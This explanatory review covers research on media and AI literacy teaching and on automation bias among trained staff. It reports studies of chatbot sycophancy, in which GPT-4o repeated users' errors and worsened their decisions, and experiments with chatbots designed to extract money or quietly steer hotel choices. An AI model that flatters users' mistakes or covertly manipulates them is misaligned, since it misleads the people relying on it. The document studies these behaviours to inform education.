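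### Better judgment or more doubt?

The American technology scholar danah boyd has argued since 2017 that media literacy can backfire. She says schools tell pupils to question everything, but pupils who have no shared idea of whom to trust may end up trusting only themselves and their own search results. She points out that the Russian state broadcaster RT used the slogan "Question More". People who doubt everything are easy to mislead because they give a careful investigation no more credit than a rumour.

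A test made up only of false headlines can't show whether a course improved pupils' judgement or only made them more suspicious. Suppose a pupil sees ten true and ten false headlines, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After a good course, she still believes eight true headlines but only two false ones. After a bad course that only makes her suspicious, she believes six true and two false. Both courses get the same score on the false headlines, even though the bad one made her doubt two more true headlines as well. Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which estimates discrimination (how well a person tells true from false) separately from bias (how ready she is to say "false" whatever she sees).

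Hoes and colleagues (2024) found evidence for boyd's worry in survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but they also made true ones seem less credible. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* reports the same pattern. In the review by Droog and colleagues, 10 of the 19 results on true information showed people getting worse at recognising it, and two showed them getting better.

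Researchers disagree more about inoculation, which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulative techniques so that they recognise them later. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players take the part of someone who spreads false stories. Tom Stafford describes in *Helping people spot misinformation* how two psychologists, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, re-analysed such studies in 2023 and concluded that inoculation had made people more suspicious but not more accurate. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. Two months later, in *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence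 that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. The dispute is unresolved, and it concerns games and videos that take minutes rather than months of lessons.

Two longer follow-ups count against the objection that media literacy teaching makes people more suspicious of everything. In a Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, participants rated false political news as less accurate four weeks later (0.27 SD), while their ratings of real political news did not change. In Bihar, pupils were slightly more doubtful of true statements just after the course, but this effect was no longer detectable four months later. General suspicion could still have shown up mainly on the false health statements, because the pupils had believed almost all the true ones to begin with. The political stories make this less likely, since pupils who had taken the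 course rated the false stories as much less accurate than the control group did and the true ones almost exactly the same.

The trials suggest that brief warnings often make people somewhat more doubtful in general, but usually reduce belief in falsehoods by more. In 9 of the 11 results on discernment that Droog and colleagues collected, the gap between belief in true and false claims widened. Whether a little extra doubt does harm depends on how doubtful people already are. In Bihar, 55 per cent of the control group believed that exorcism can cure snake bites, so more suspicion was probably healthy. But *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people already tell true news from fact-checked false news well (1.12 SD) and are somewhat more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. Teaching them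 to be more suspicious addresses a mistake they seldom make. The meta-analysis also suggests that people who fall for false news may have the skills to spot it but lack the motivation to use them.

Teaching pupils what to trust may matter as much as teaching them what to doubt. The lateral reading lesson on the malaria charity ends with students trusting a site that had looked suspicious. An AI course could similarly pair a tool that fails its tests with one that passes them. But lateral reading works only when somebody else has published something about the source, which limits its use for scrutinising AI. A pupil could use it to check a software company's claim that its fraud detector is 95 per cent accurate, if an auditor or a newspaper has examined the product. Maria cannot use it to check her own score, because no website has information about her file. *Countermeasures to misinformation*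 (Gopalan, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 398 studies, finds that media literacy programmes show some promise but have worked mainly against online misinformation, which a letter from a benefits office is not.

### What the mandates require

Finland has had media literacy in its school curriculum the longest. Its national core curriculum for basic education, in use since 2016, includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce many kinds of text and media, as one of seven broad competences that teachers of every subject are responsible for teaching. Multiliteracy has no weekly lesson or fixed number of hours, so teachers have freedom in how they teach it. They are unusually well prepared to use that freedom, since class teachers need a master's degree.

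American states rely on shorter texts. Illinois passed a law in 2021 that requires every public high school to teach a unit on media literacy, starting in the 2022–23 school year. The unit must cover how to evaluate media messages and a plan for engaging others in respectful discussion of an issue, which is closer to civic action than anything in the Bihar course. The law does not specify the unit's length, so a district could comply with one lesson or twenty. The state board of education must make teaching materials and training available, but teachers do not have to take the training.

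New Jersey's law, signed in January 2023, covers younger pupils as well. It requires the state to adopt information literacy standards from kindergarten to the final year of school, which set what pupils should know rather than how many hours they spend on the subject. California's 2023 media literacy law is weaker because, like the state's later AI literacy law, it only asks a commission to consider the subject.

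None of these texts guarantees what the successful trials had: a fixed number of sessions, a tested lesson plan and teachers trained to use it. Almost any school system could afford the six hours of teaching given in Bihar and in Wineburg and colleagues' district, so cost is not much of an excuse. The American laws leave these choices to schools. The states that adopted the citizenship test did the same and ended up without records of what schools had done.

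Nobody has measured whether any of the four mandates changed pupils' behaviour. Amar and colleagues found no rigorous evaluation even of the general model these governments have adopted, in which a teacher gives lessons in class over a long period. The closest was a study of a six-week course in Nigeria, whose results they considered unreliable because of its small sample and other flaws. Finland's supporters often cite its first place in the Media Literacy Index, a ranking of European countries by the Open Society Institute in Sofia. But the index combines press freedom, school test results, trust in other people and online participation, which are conditions that probably help people resist misinformation. It would rank Finland highly even if Finnish schools had never taught media literacy.

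A proper evaluation is possible but getting harder. Illinois introduced its requirement in all public high schools at once, so researchers would have to compare its pupils with those in other states, using the same test before and after 2022, and no such test was in place. The OECD's 2029 assessment of media and AI literacy will provide comparable scores for many countries, but there is no earlier round to compare them with, and it will test what 15-year-olds can do in an exam room. States that have not yet started could still learn a good deal by choosing at random which districts begin first, then measuring what pupils do when they have not been told it is a test, such as how many check a claim before passing it on.

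## What does teaching AI literacy change in the people taught?

Researchers usually evaluate media literacy lessons by testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones, but early AI literacy research mostly relied on people's own ratings of how much they knew. In mid-2024 a systematic review by Lintner, which Verí uses as a baseline, found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of them based on self-report. Researchers have since written better tests, and in a few experiments they now record how people interact with a chatbot after a lesson.

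### The trouble with self-ratings

Verí's pooled correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy is about 0.06, based on correlations of 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. Self-ratings therefore account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores (the square of the correlation). The tests in the two larger studies correlated at almost 0.6 with another objective test of AI knowledge, so bad tests do not explain the weak correlation.

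The estimate is based on limited evidence, since all three studies sampled German-speaking adults and used versions of the same questionnaire. The largest study's figures are also inconsistent. A correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about 0.02, but the published p-value is 0.11. Perhaps fewer people completed both measures than Verí had to assume, in which case this study has too much weight in the average. When Verí added another team's study of 288 teachers, the estimate rose to 0.08. The correlations among the teachers ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on which parts of the questionnaire and test were compared. A true correlation of 0.2 is therefore possible in some groups, but even that would leave 96 per cent of the variation in test scores unexplained.

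A gain on a questionnaire may still reflect real learning. If a course taught every pupil the same amount, and each then raised their self-rating by one point, the gain would be real even though ratings and scores were unrelated from pupil to pupil. But self-ratings could rise just as much if the course had taught only some vocabulary, or had only made pupils more comfortable with the subject. A very good course might even lower self-ratings by showing pupils how much they didn't know. A ministry that evaluates its AI lessons by asking pupils whether they now understand AI will mostly find out how confident they feel.

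A test of knowledge is better, but it still needs a comparison group. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) studied 605 US adults, each working on one of four topics, such as fairness or the assumptions built into datasets. A third used an interactive simulation for at least five minutes, a third read the same explanation as a PDF, and a third had no tutorial. All of them answered questions about realistic cases before and afterwards. One case was based on Amazon's recruiting tool, which had marked down female applicants, and participants had to identify the problem and choose a remedy.

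On datasets, the simulation group's scores rose from 53 to 67 per cent. The group with no tutorial also improved, from 46 to 58 per cent, presumably because the first round of questions had shown them what to look for. Across all topics, and allowing for people's starting scores, the simulation group finished about 4 points ahead of those who had no tutorial and 1 point ahead of those who read the PDF. Either lead could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that simulations improve AI literacy, largely because scores rose significantly within the simulation group, but scores also rose significantly within the no-tutorial group on at least one topic.

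They also list greater self-reported confidence as a benefit of simulations. This is a doubtful benefit for scrutiny, because someone whose confidence has grown faster than their knowledge may see less reason to check what a system tells them.

Even the best tests leave out a lot. Verí sorts the existing measures into four areas: knowing about AI and using it, checking what it produces, relying on it to the right degree, and controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Verí found no validated test that covers everything involved in controlling an agent, including limiting its permissions, noticing that its plan has failed and checking that it did what it reported. All four areas also concern people who use AI, and Maria, whose housing support depends on a wrong fraud score, is not using it. Full marks in every area would not show whether she could contest the refusal.

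### Two hours in a French middle school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, measured behaviour directly by giving 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 six science problems to solve in class with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt to type in. Half of these prompts contained everything the chatbot needed. The other half omitted important details, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer. The researchers did not tell the pupils about the difference. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wished and wrote a solution in their own words.

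Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop. It covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups on tasks from other subjects. They received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
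| Accepted a weak suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark for the solutions, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the other group, a large difference for two hours of teaching. They scored only modestly higher, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and both groups scored poorly even with a chatbot to help them.

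As with media literacy, the question is whether teaching improves judgement or only spreads doubt. Workshop pupils rejected more of the weak prompts than other pupils did, and also more of the good ones, though the difference on good prompts was small enough to be chance. Clerc and colleagues found that the workshop group was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but not significantly so (p = 0.15). Two other results suggest that the pupils had learned more than suspicion. They were better at judging when the chatbot's answer was correct. And pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower on a problem when they rejected a good prompt than when they kept it, whereas workshop pupils scored no lower, apparently because they knew what a replacement had to contain.

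The design weakens all of these findings. Classes attended the workshop according to the school's timetable rather than by random assignment. Clerc and colleagues point out that the groups had given similar answers to a questionnaire about chatbots beforehand, but this is weak evidence that the groups were comparable, because the answers were unrelated to pupils' marks (r = 0.01). The analysis also treats pupils as independent, although classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too low.

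Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker or less interested than the workshop pupils who took it, the results overstate the workshop's effect. To erase the lead in marks, the absent pupils would have had to average about 7.2 out of 20, roughly one standard deviation below the workshop pupils who took the test. That is unlikely, but a smaller shortfall would still have reduced the lead, which was only just significant (p = 0.04).

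The test also resembled the lesson, since pupils judged ready-made prompts in both, in different subjects but in much the same format. At home they would write their own. Two days is also a short time, given how quickly the effect of Facebook's tips on false news faded. Clerc and colleagues present the result as a short-term change in behaviour, not lasting learning. They also cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

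The pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is much weaker than current systems. Its answers were visibly poor when the prompt was weak, but pupils may find it harder to notice when a stronger model fills the gaps in a vague question with plausible guesses.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user's mistakes

Clerc and colleagues left out some harder skills, including deciding not to use AI at all, checking its claims against outside sources, and noticing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user who is wrong. Sycophancy is hard to catch because the bad advice matches what the user already believes.

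Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training helps. They recruited 60 adults, aged 50 on average, with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for an imagined survival emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking. Each person did this twice before and twice after the training.

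The chatbot's advice depended heavily on what people told it. Each additional wrong item in someone's first ranking added, on average, about a quarter of a wrong item to the chatbot's recommendations. The more of a person's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse that person's final ranking was. People who knew the least at the start therefore got the worst advice.

Everyone then watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. After that, 28 people learned general rules for writing clear prompts, and the other 32 learned to resist sycophancy by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The one clear effect of the sycophancy training was that the chatbot became less likely to put a person's wrong items in exactly the positions the person had given them, with odds about three-quarters lower than in the other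 group. But the chatbot still repeated the wrong items about as often as before, and neither group's final rankings improved.

Since both groups had the AI literacy video, the experiment compares two kinds of training and cannot show how either compares with no training. The group that learned about sycophancy started with more mirroring, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. With only 60 people, Koyuturk and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement in final decisions. They conclude that training may not be enough and that the systems themselves need to change. That seems right, because the AI still repeated people's mistakes back to them even when they had just learned the technique.

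### Playing the part of the model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to make people harder to persuade by showing them how a language model becomes persuasive. Participants in their online tutorial play the model. They first predict the next word in a text, as models do in their initial training, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies will earn a higher reward. A score moves up or down after each choice. The examples include sentences with gender stereotypes, a weight-loss sales pitch and a demonstration of how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade someone.

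The experiment included 274 American adults. About half did the tutorial and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means without giving a cause, and the third helped the person book a hotel but promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

People who had done the tutorial had 42 per cent lower odds of giving in than people in the video group (p = 0.045). Odds are not the same as chances, so if 50 of every 100 people in the video group gave in, about 37 in the tutorial group would. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a very large effect to almost none.

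The size of this result is clearer than its meaning, because the overall figure counts refusing Save the Children as a success, just as it counts refusing the chatbot that begged for no reason. Fan and colleagues note that, among those who paid, tutorial participants gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61), which would suggest that they could tell the two apart. But these averages cover only the people who paid, and the tutorial had changed who paid. Participants earned $12 an hour, so these amounts also suggest that they were not risking their own money.

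Tutorial participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible than other participants did, even though it was steering them towards particular hotels. Fan and colleagues class this scenario as ethical persuasion and treat the higher rating as a benefit. The rating could equally mean that people had learned to recognise an open request for money and then relaxed when a system influenced them quietly, through the order and labelling of the choices. Commercial AI will probably use this quieter influence more often than open requests.

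In all of these experiments, participants used a chatbot or answered questions about AI. The longest gap between lesson and test was two days, for the French pupils. None of the researchers recorded whether anyone later asked for an explanation of a decision, supported somebody else's complaint or took part in a consultation, so the experiments don't show whether the teaching affects these actions. The Bihar trial of media literacy shows that a larger and longer study of this kind of teaching is feasible.

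### Do people who know more trust AI less?

If AI literacy supports scrutiny, people who understand AI should be less easily impressed by it. Some evidence fits this. Tully and colleagues (2025) linked lower AI literacy to greater receptivity to AI. One plausible reason is that AI seems more marvellous to people who don't know how it works.

The kind of knowledge may matter too. Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026), whose work Verí reviews, gave 800 internet-using adults in Israel a 26-question test on AI technology, its users and its place in society. The test distinguished knowledge of facts and procedures from epistemic knowledge, roughly an understanding of what justifies believing something. People who had more epistemic knowledge, or who knew more about AI and society, trusted generative AI less. This favours lessons on what justifies believing AI systems or not, and on who runs them,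 over lessons confined to writing prompts.

Both findings are correlations, and causation could run the other way. People who already distrust AI companies may read more about AI's harms and so do better on questions about society. Lower trust also isn't the same as better judgement, just as it wasn't in the media literacy trials. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after the specially designed tutorial and by almost as much after the ordinary history video, so the fall is weak evidence that either one improved people's judgement.

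Teaching people a little about AI may also make them overconfident, though the experiments offer only hints of this. Tutorial participants in Fan and colleagues' study rated their own AI literacy about four points higher than the others did, on a scale that runs to 70, which may reflect new knowledge or only a new feeling of competence. An earlier French study, which Clerc and colleagues describe, found that middle-school pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from weak ones. When researchers define "the more literate" by self-rating, the group will include people who simply think highly of themselves, which builds overconfidence into the result. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same people an objective test before and after a course, and ask them each time to predict their scores.

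The largest body of data is the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, which cover more than 760,000 pupils aged 15 in 91 countries and economies. In these results, pupils who regularly use AI for general purposes and have had opportunities at school to develop AI literacy tend to score slightly higher in science. But these opportunities are more common among socially advantaged pupils, who do better at school anyway, so the lessons may have contributed nothing to the scores. This inequality is an argument for a mandate, because if schools teach AI literacy only where they have the money and staff, the pupils least likely to learn about it at home will miss it. In American civics, those pupils seemed to gain most from a requirement.

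### What PISA will test in 2029

PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in its next round. In the 2025 round, 83 per cent of pupils in OECD countries said they check the credibility of sources, although 37 per cent said they check and still put common sense ahead of scientific evidence. Pupils who say they check may not do it well, as research on lateral reading found, so there is a strong case for testing them instead of asking them.

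*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the new test will measure. It defines media and AI literacy as the competences needed to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. The five competences are acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using content, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating online, and creating content. The expert group recommends giving a quarter of the testing time to analysis, a quarter to creation and half to the other three. According to the slides *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*, the test will last one hour, followed by a six-minute questionnaire.

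Some tasks will be short multiple-choice questions. In longer ones, pupils will work in a simulated online environment with a browser, a chat tool and several sources, and the test will record what they do. This comes much closer to measuring behaviour than a questionnaire can. One proposed task has pupils practise lateral reading within the simulation by looking up an author's expertise and funding, or tracing a photograph with a reverse image search.

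The draft does mention institutions. One of its main ideas is that economic and political interests drive the technology industry and affect how companies develop and deploy AI. Its sample questions for pupils include who benefits from a message, and it lists AI companies as one possible answer. Citizenship is one of the five purposes tasks will cover, and pupils at the highest level of online participation should try to promote transparency and social justice.

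The 15 sample tasks, three for each competence, contain much less of this. Pupils decide whether to share a photo or accept cookies, sort files into folders, change privacy settings, identify advertisements and AI-generated images, give feedback to classmates and make a meme. The closest any task comes to investigating an organisation is looking up an author's funding. No task has a pupil question a decision that a school, employer or public office made with AI. This is partly because the test is about media. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues leave AI outside media mainly to AILit, whose final version dropped the activity on credit scores. An AI system that scores benefit claims is therefore at the edge of AILit's scope and outside the test's.

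The questionnaire may record some civic behaviour, since one of its proposed measures covers how pupils take part in media, including online activism. But pupils will report this themselves, and in the same six minutes they must also answer questions about their attitudes to AI, their privacy habits and the lessons they have had.

PISA will first test pupils' media and AI literacy in 2029, after a field trial in 2028, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that more than 90 countries and economies will take part. The results of the 2025 round came out in September 2026, so the first media and AI literacy scores would come out in about September 2030 if the interval is similar. By then, compulsory AI lessons in Beijing and the UAE will be five years old.

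Another international study, ICILS, tests the computer skills of slightly younger pupils, aged 13 and 14. In 2028 it will include AI tasks for every participating country, according to an interview with the European Commission published by the study's organisers, IEA (2025). The tasks belong to the part of the study on computational thinking, so they may focus more on the technical side of AI.

PISA's scores will show where pupils do well, but not whether a mandate caused this, because countries that require AI lessons also differ from others in many ways. The test may matter more through its influence on what schools teach, since governments watch their PISA rankings closely. Influencing teaching was also the hope behind the American citizenship test. The draft can still be revised after the pilot study and the field trial. If it included one long task in which pupils receive an automated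 refusal, find out which data it was based on and write an objection, education ministries in dozens of countries would have a reason to add that exercise to their lessons.

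## Do trained staff catch an AI system's mistakes?

Under the EU AI Act, employers must support their staff's AI literacy, and those that use high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Both duties protect the public only if a trained person notices when the system is wrong and overrules it. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this "an assumption that does not always hold true". Experiments on doctors, benefits advisers, passport officers and army cadets support the agency's doubt, though few compare people with and without AI training.

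### Why people accept wrong answers

The main obstacle is automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, which aviation researchers described long before chatbots existed. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the early experiments, it affects experts as well as novices, and training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still make a difference. In some experiments, people who had met a system's errors during training checked it more carefully afterwards. But a course that only describes automation bias may not change much.

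Time pressure makes automation bias worse. The 2010 review found that people monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A benefits clerk with forty files to close by five o'clock can accept a fraud score with one click, but checking it means opening the payslips. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

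A chatbot's fluency probably adds to the problem, because it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing it directly. In this experiment, 95 people judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, with GPT-4's verdict on the screen. When GPT-4 was wrong, people made more mistakes if they also saw its written reasons. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message did not have this effect.

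People who see an AI system's answer first may also look for reasons to agree with it instead of forming their own view. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced, who did better but still misread more than half of these mammograms.

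### Forty-four trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether physicians with AI literacy training are also vulnerable to this bias. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Most employers are likely to offer far less training.

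Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, then marked the answers on the range of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

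Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 per cent.

These averages understate the harm in the flawed cases. If the errors did damage only where they occurred, the loss in those three cases was twice the average, or about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still. But the same reasoning implies that physicians in the second group still put the right diagnosis first in roughly six out of ten flawed cases.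 They had more than twelve minutes per case, much longer than a clerk usually has to check a fraud score.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same wrong advice to untrained physicians. If untrained physicians lost 25 points, compared with 14 for the trained ones, the training would have reduced the loss by 11 points. That would be a large benefit, even though trained physicians still made many mistakes. If untrained physicians also lost 14 points, the 20 hours of training would have given no protection.

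The fall in scores may simply be the effect of wrong information. A doctor given a wrong laboratory result would also diagnose worse, but that would not show a bias towards laboratories. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. The comparison group also received correct advice rather than none, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the help it received.

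If people follow wrong advice from any source, not only from AI, the harm to a misdiagnosed patient is the same, but the best remedy may differ. Lessons on how language models work may do less good than better knowledge of the subject and an independent check. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, fits this view. Those further on in their training were much less likely to be misled by wrong AI estimates.

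### Better with AI, but worse than AI alone

An earlier trial by the Lahore team shows why hospitals might want these tools despite the errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for the 58 AI-trained physicians who completed the trial. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for those with conventional resources only. The two groups took about the same time per case.

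The researchers concluded that AI education is critically needed, but they randomised access to the model, not the training, so the trial doesn't measure how much the training contributed. By contrast, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave American physicians GPT-4 without such a course and found little benefit. Training may explain the difference, but so may differences in the doctors, cases and conventional resources.

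The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, concludes that human overseers may make care worse where AI alone is consistently better than people alone. Overruling a system improves decisions only if the person is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree. A course that only made staff more willing to overrule AI could therefore do harm.

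### Benefits advisers, passport officers and cadets

Benefits advice is closer to the situation of Maria, the housing applicant. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for public benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions on the rules for food assistance. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

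| Question difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

Unlike the physicians' trial, this experiment had a group without any advice, so it shows that wrong suggestions are worse than no advice. The harm was greatest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves, although there were only four of these. Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04. Years of experience and regular use of chatbots made little difference to their scores.

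Even so, caseworkers with a chatbot scored 21 percentage points higher on the whole test on average, and those with the least accurate chatbots still gained 8 points. A typical client would be better off if the adviser had a chatbot, but a client whose question the chatbot got wrong would be worse off than with no chatbot. This also weakens the hope that intermediaries will make up for what claimants don't know, because an adviser helping Maria to appeal may rely on a chatbot too.

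Few studies outside medicine compare trained with untrained staff, and in most of those the training was for the job, not in AI. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport officers on a task from their daily work. For each applicant, software picked out eight similar faces from a passport database, and the officer had 18 seconds to decide whether any of them showed the applicant. The 24 officers, who had received limited training, were right 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for 48 untrained people. Length of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent more of their day comparing faces, were right 69.1 per cent of the time. Training may explain their higher score, but so may natural ability, feedback or working alongside other specialists.

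In Chen and colleagues' experiment, trained tutors resisted GPT-4's errors somewhat better than members of the public. When GPT-4 was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 74 per cent. But the tutors also rejected more of its correct verdicts, and their overall accuracy was lower (71 per cent against 75). The tutors were more sceptical but no better at telling right from wrong, a pattern also seen in some media literacy trials.

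The comparison most favourable to trained staff comes from the military. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. When an algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the public.

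All West Point cadets learn about AI, but Kahn and colleagues cannot show that this is why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and future officers have reasons to take target identification seriously that paid survey respondents lack. After accounting for the difference between the two groups, they found that people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. Both groups changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an algorithm, which suggests that wrong information misleads people whatever its source.

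Some of the worst results elsewhere could have occurred because participants lacked motivation or the tasks weren't relevant to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger where online workers judged matters they knew nothing about. Results from unmotivated participants may therefore not apply to trained staff. The results for radiologists and physicians still count, because they were working in their own field, though no real patient depended on their answers.

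Training can work when it is narrow and people practise on the kind of error they will meet. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a brief lesson from experts on the flaws in AI-generated images helped analysts distinguish them from real ones. It also made analysts better at recognising real images, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Similarly, a benefits clerk could practise on files in which the system had attached the wrong person's earnings.

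It is harder to establish how much of any training carries over into everyday work. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, point out that evidence on AI literacy training for educators consists largely of self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They trained 87 university educators, who then built chatbots, and analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. The way the educators tested their chatbots did not match how people later used them.

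### Warnings and second opinions

The simplest remedy is to tell staff that the system makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly students, who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. The researchers planted three errors in each of two rounds. By some measures, people who were warned about errors looked at more of the detailed information. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose better applicants. The task was easy, with people choosing more than four of the five best applicants on average, so the experiment could have missed a benefit. Still, the result is a poor sign for short courses, because the warning increased people's confidence without improving their choices.

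Another group learned that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. They reported feeling more responsible than the others but did no more checking. Employers should not expect better oversight from making staff sign a statement accepting responsibility for AI-assisted decisions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed what physicians saw on the screen. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families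 supplied the ratings. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

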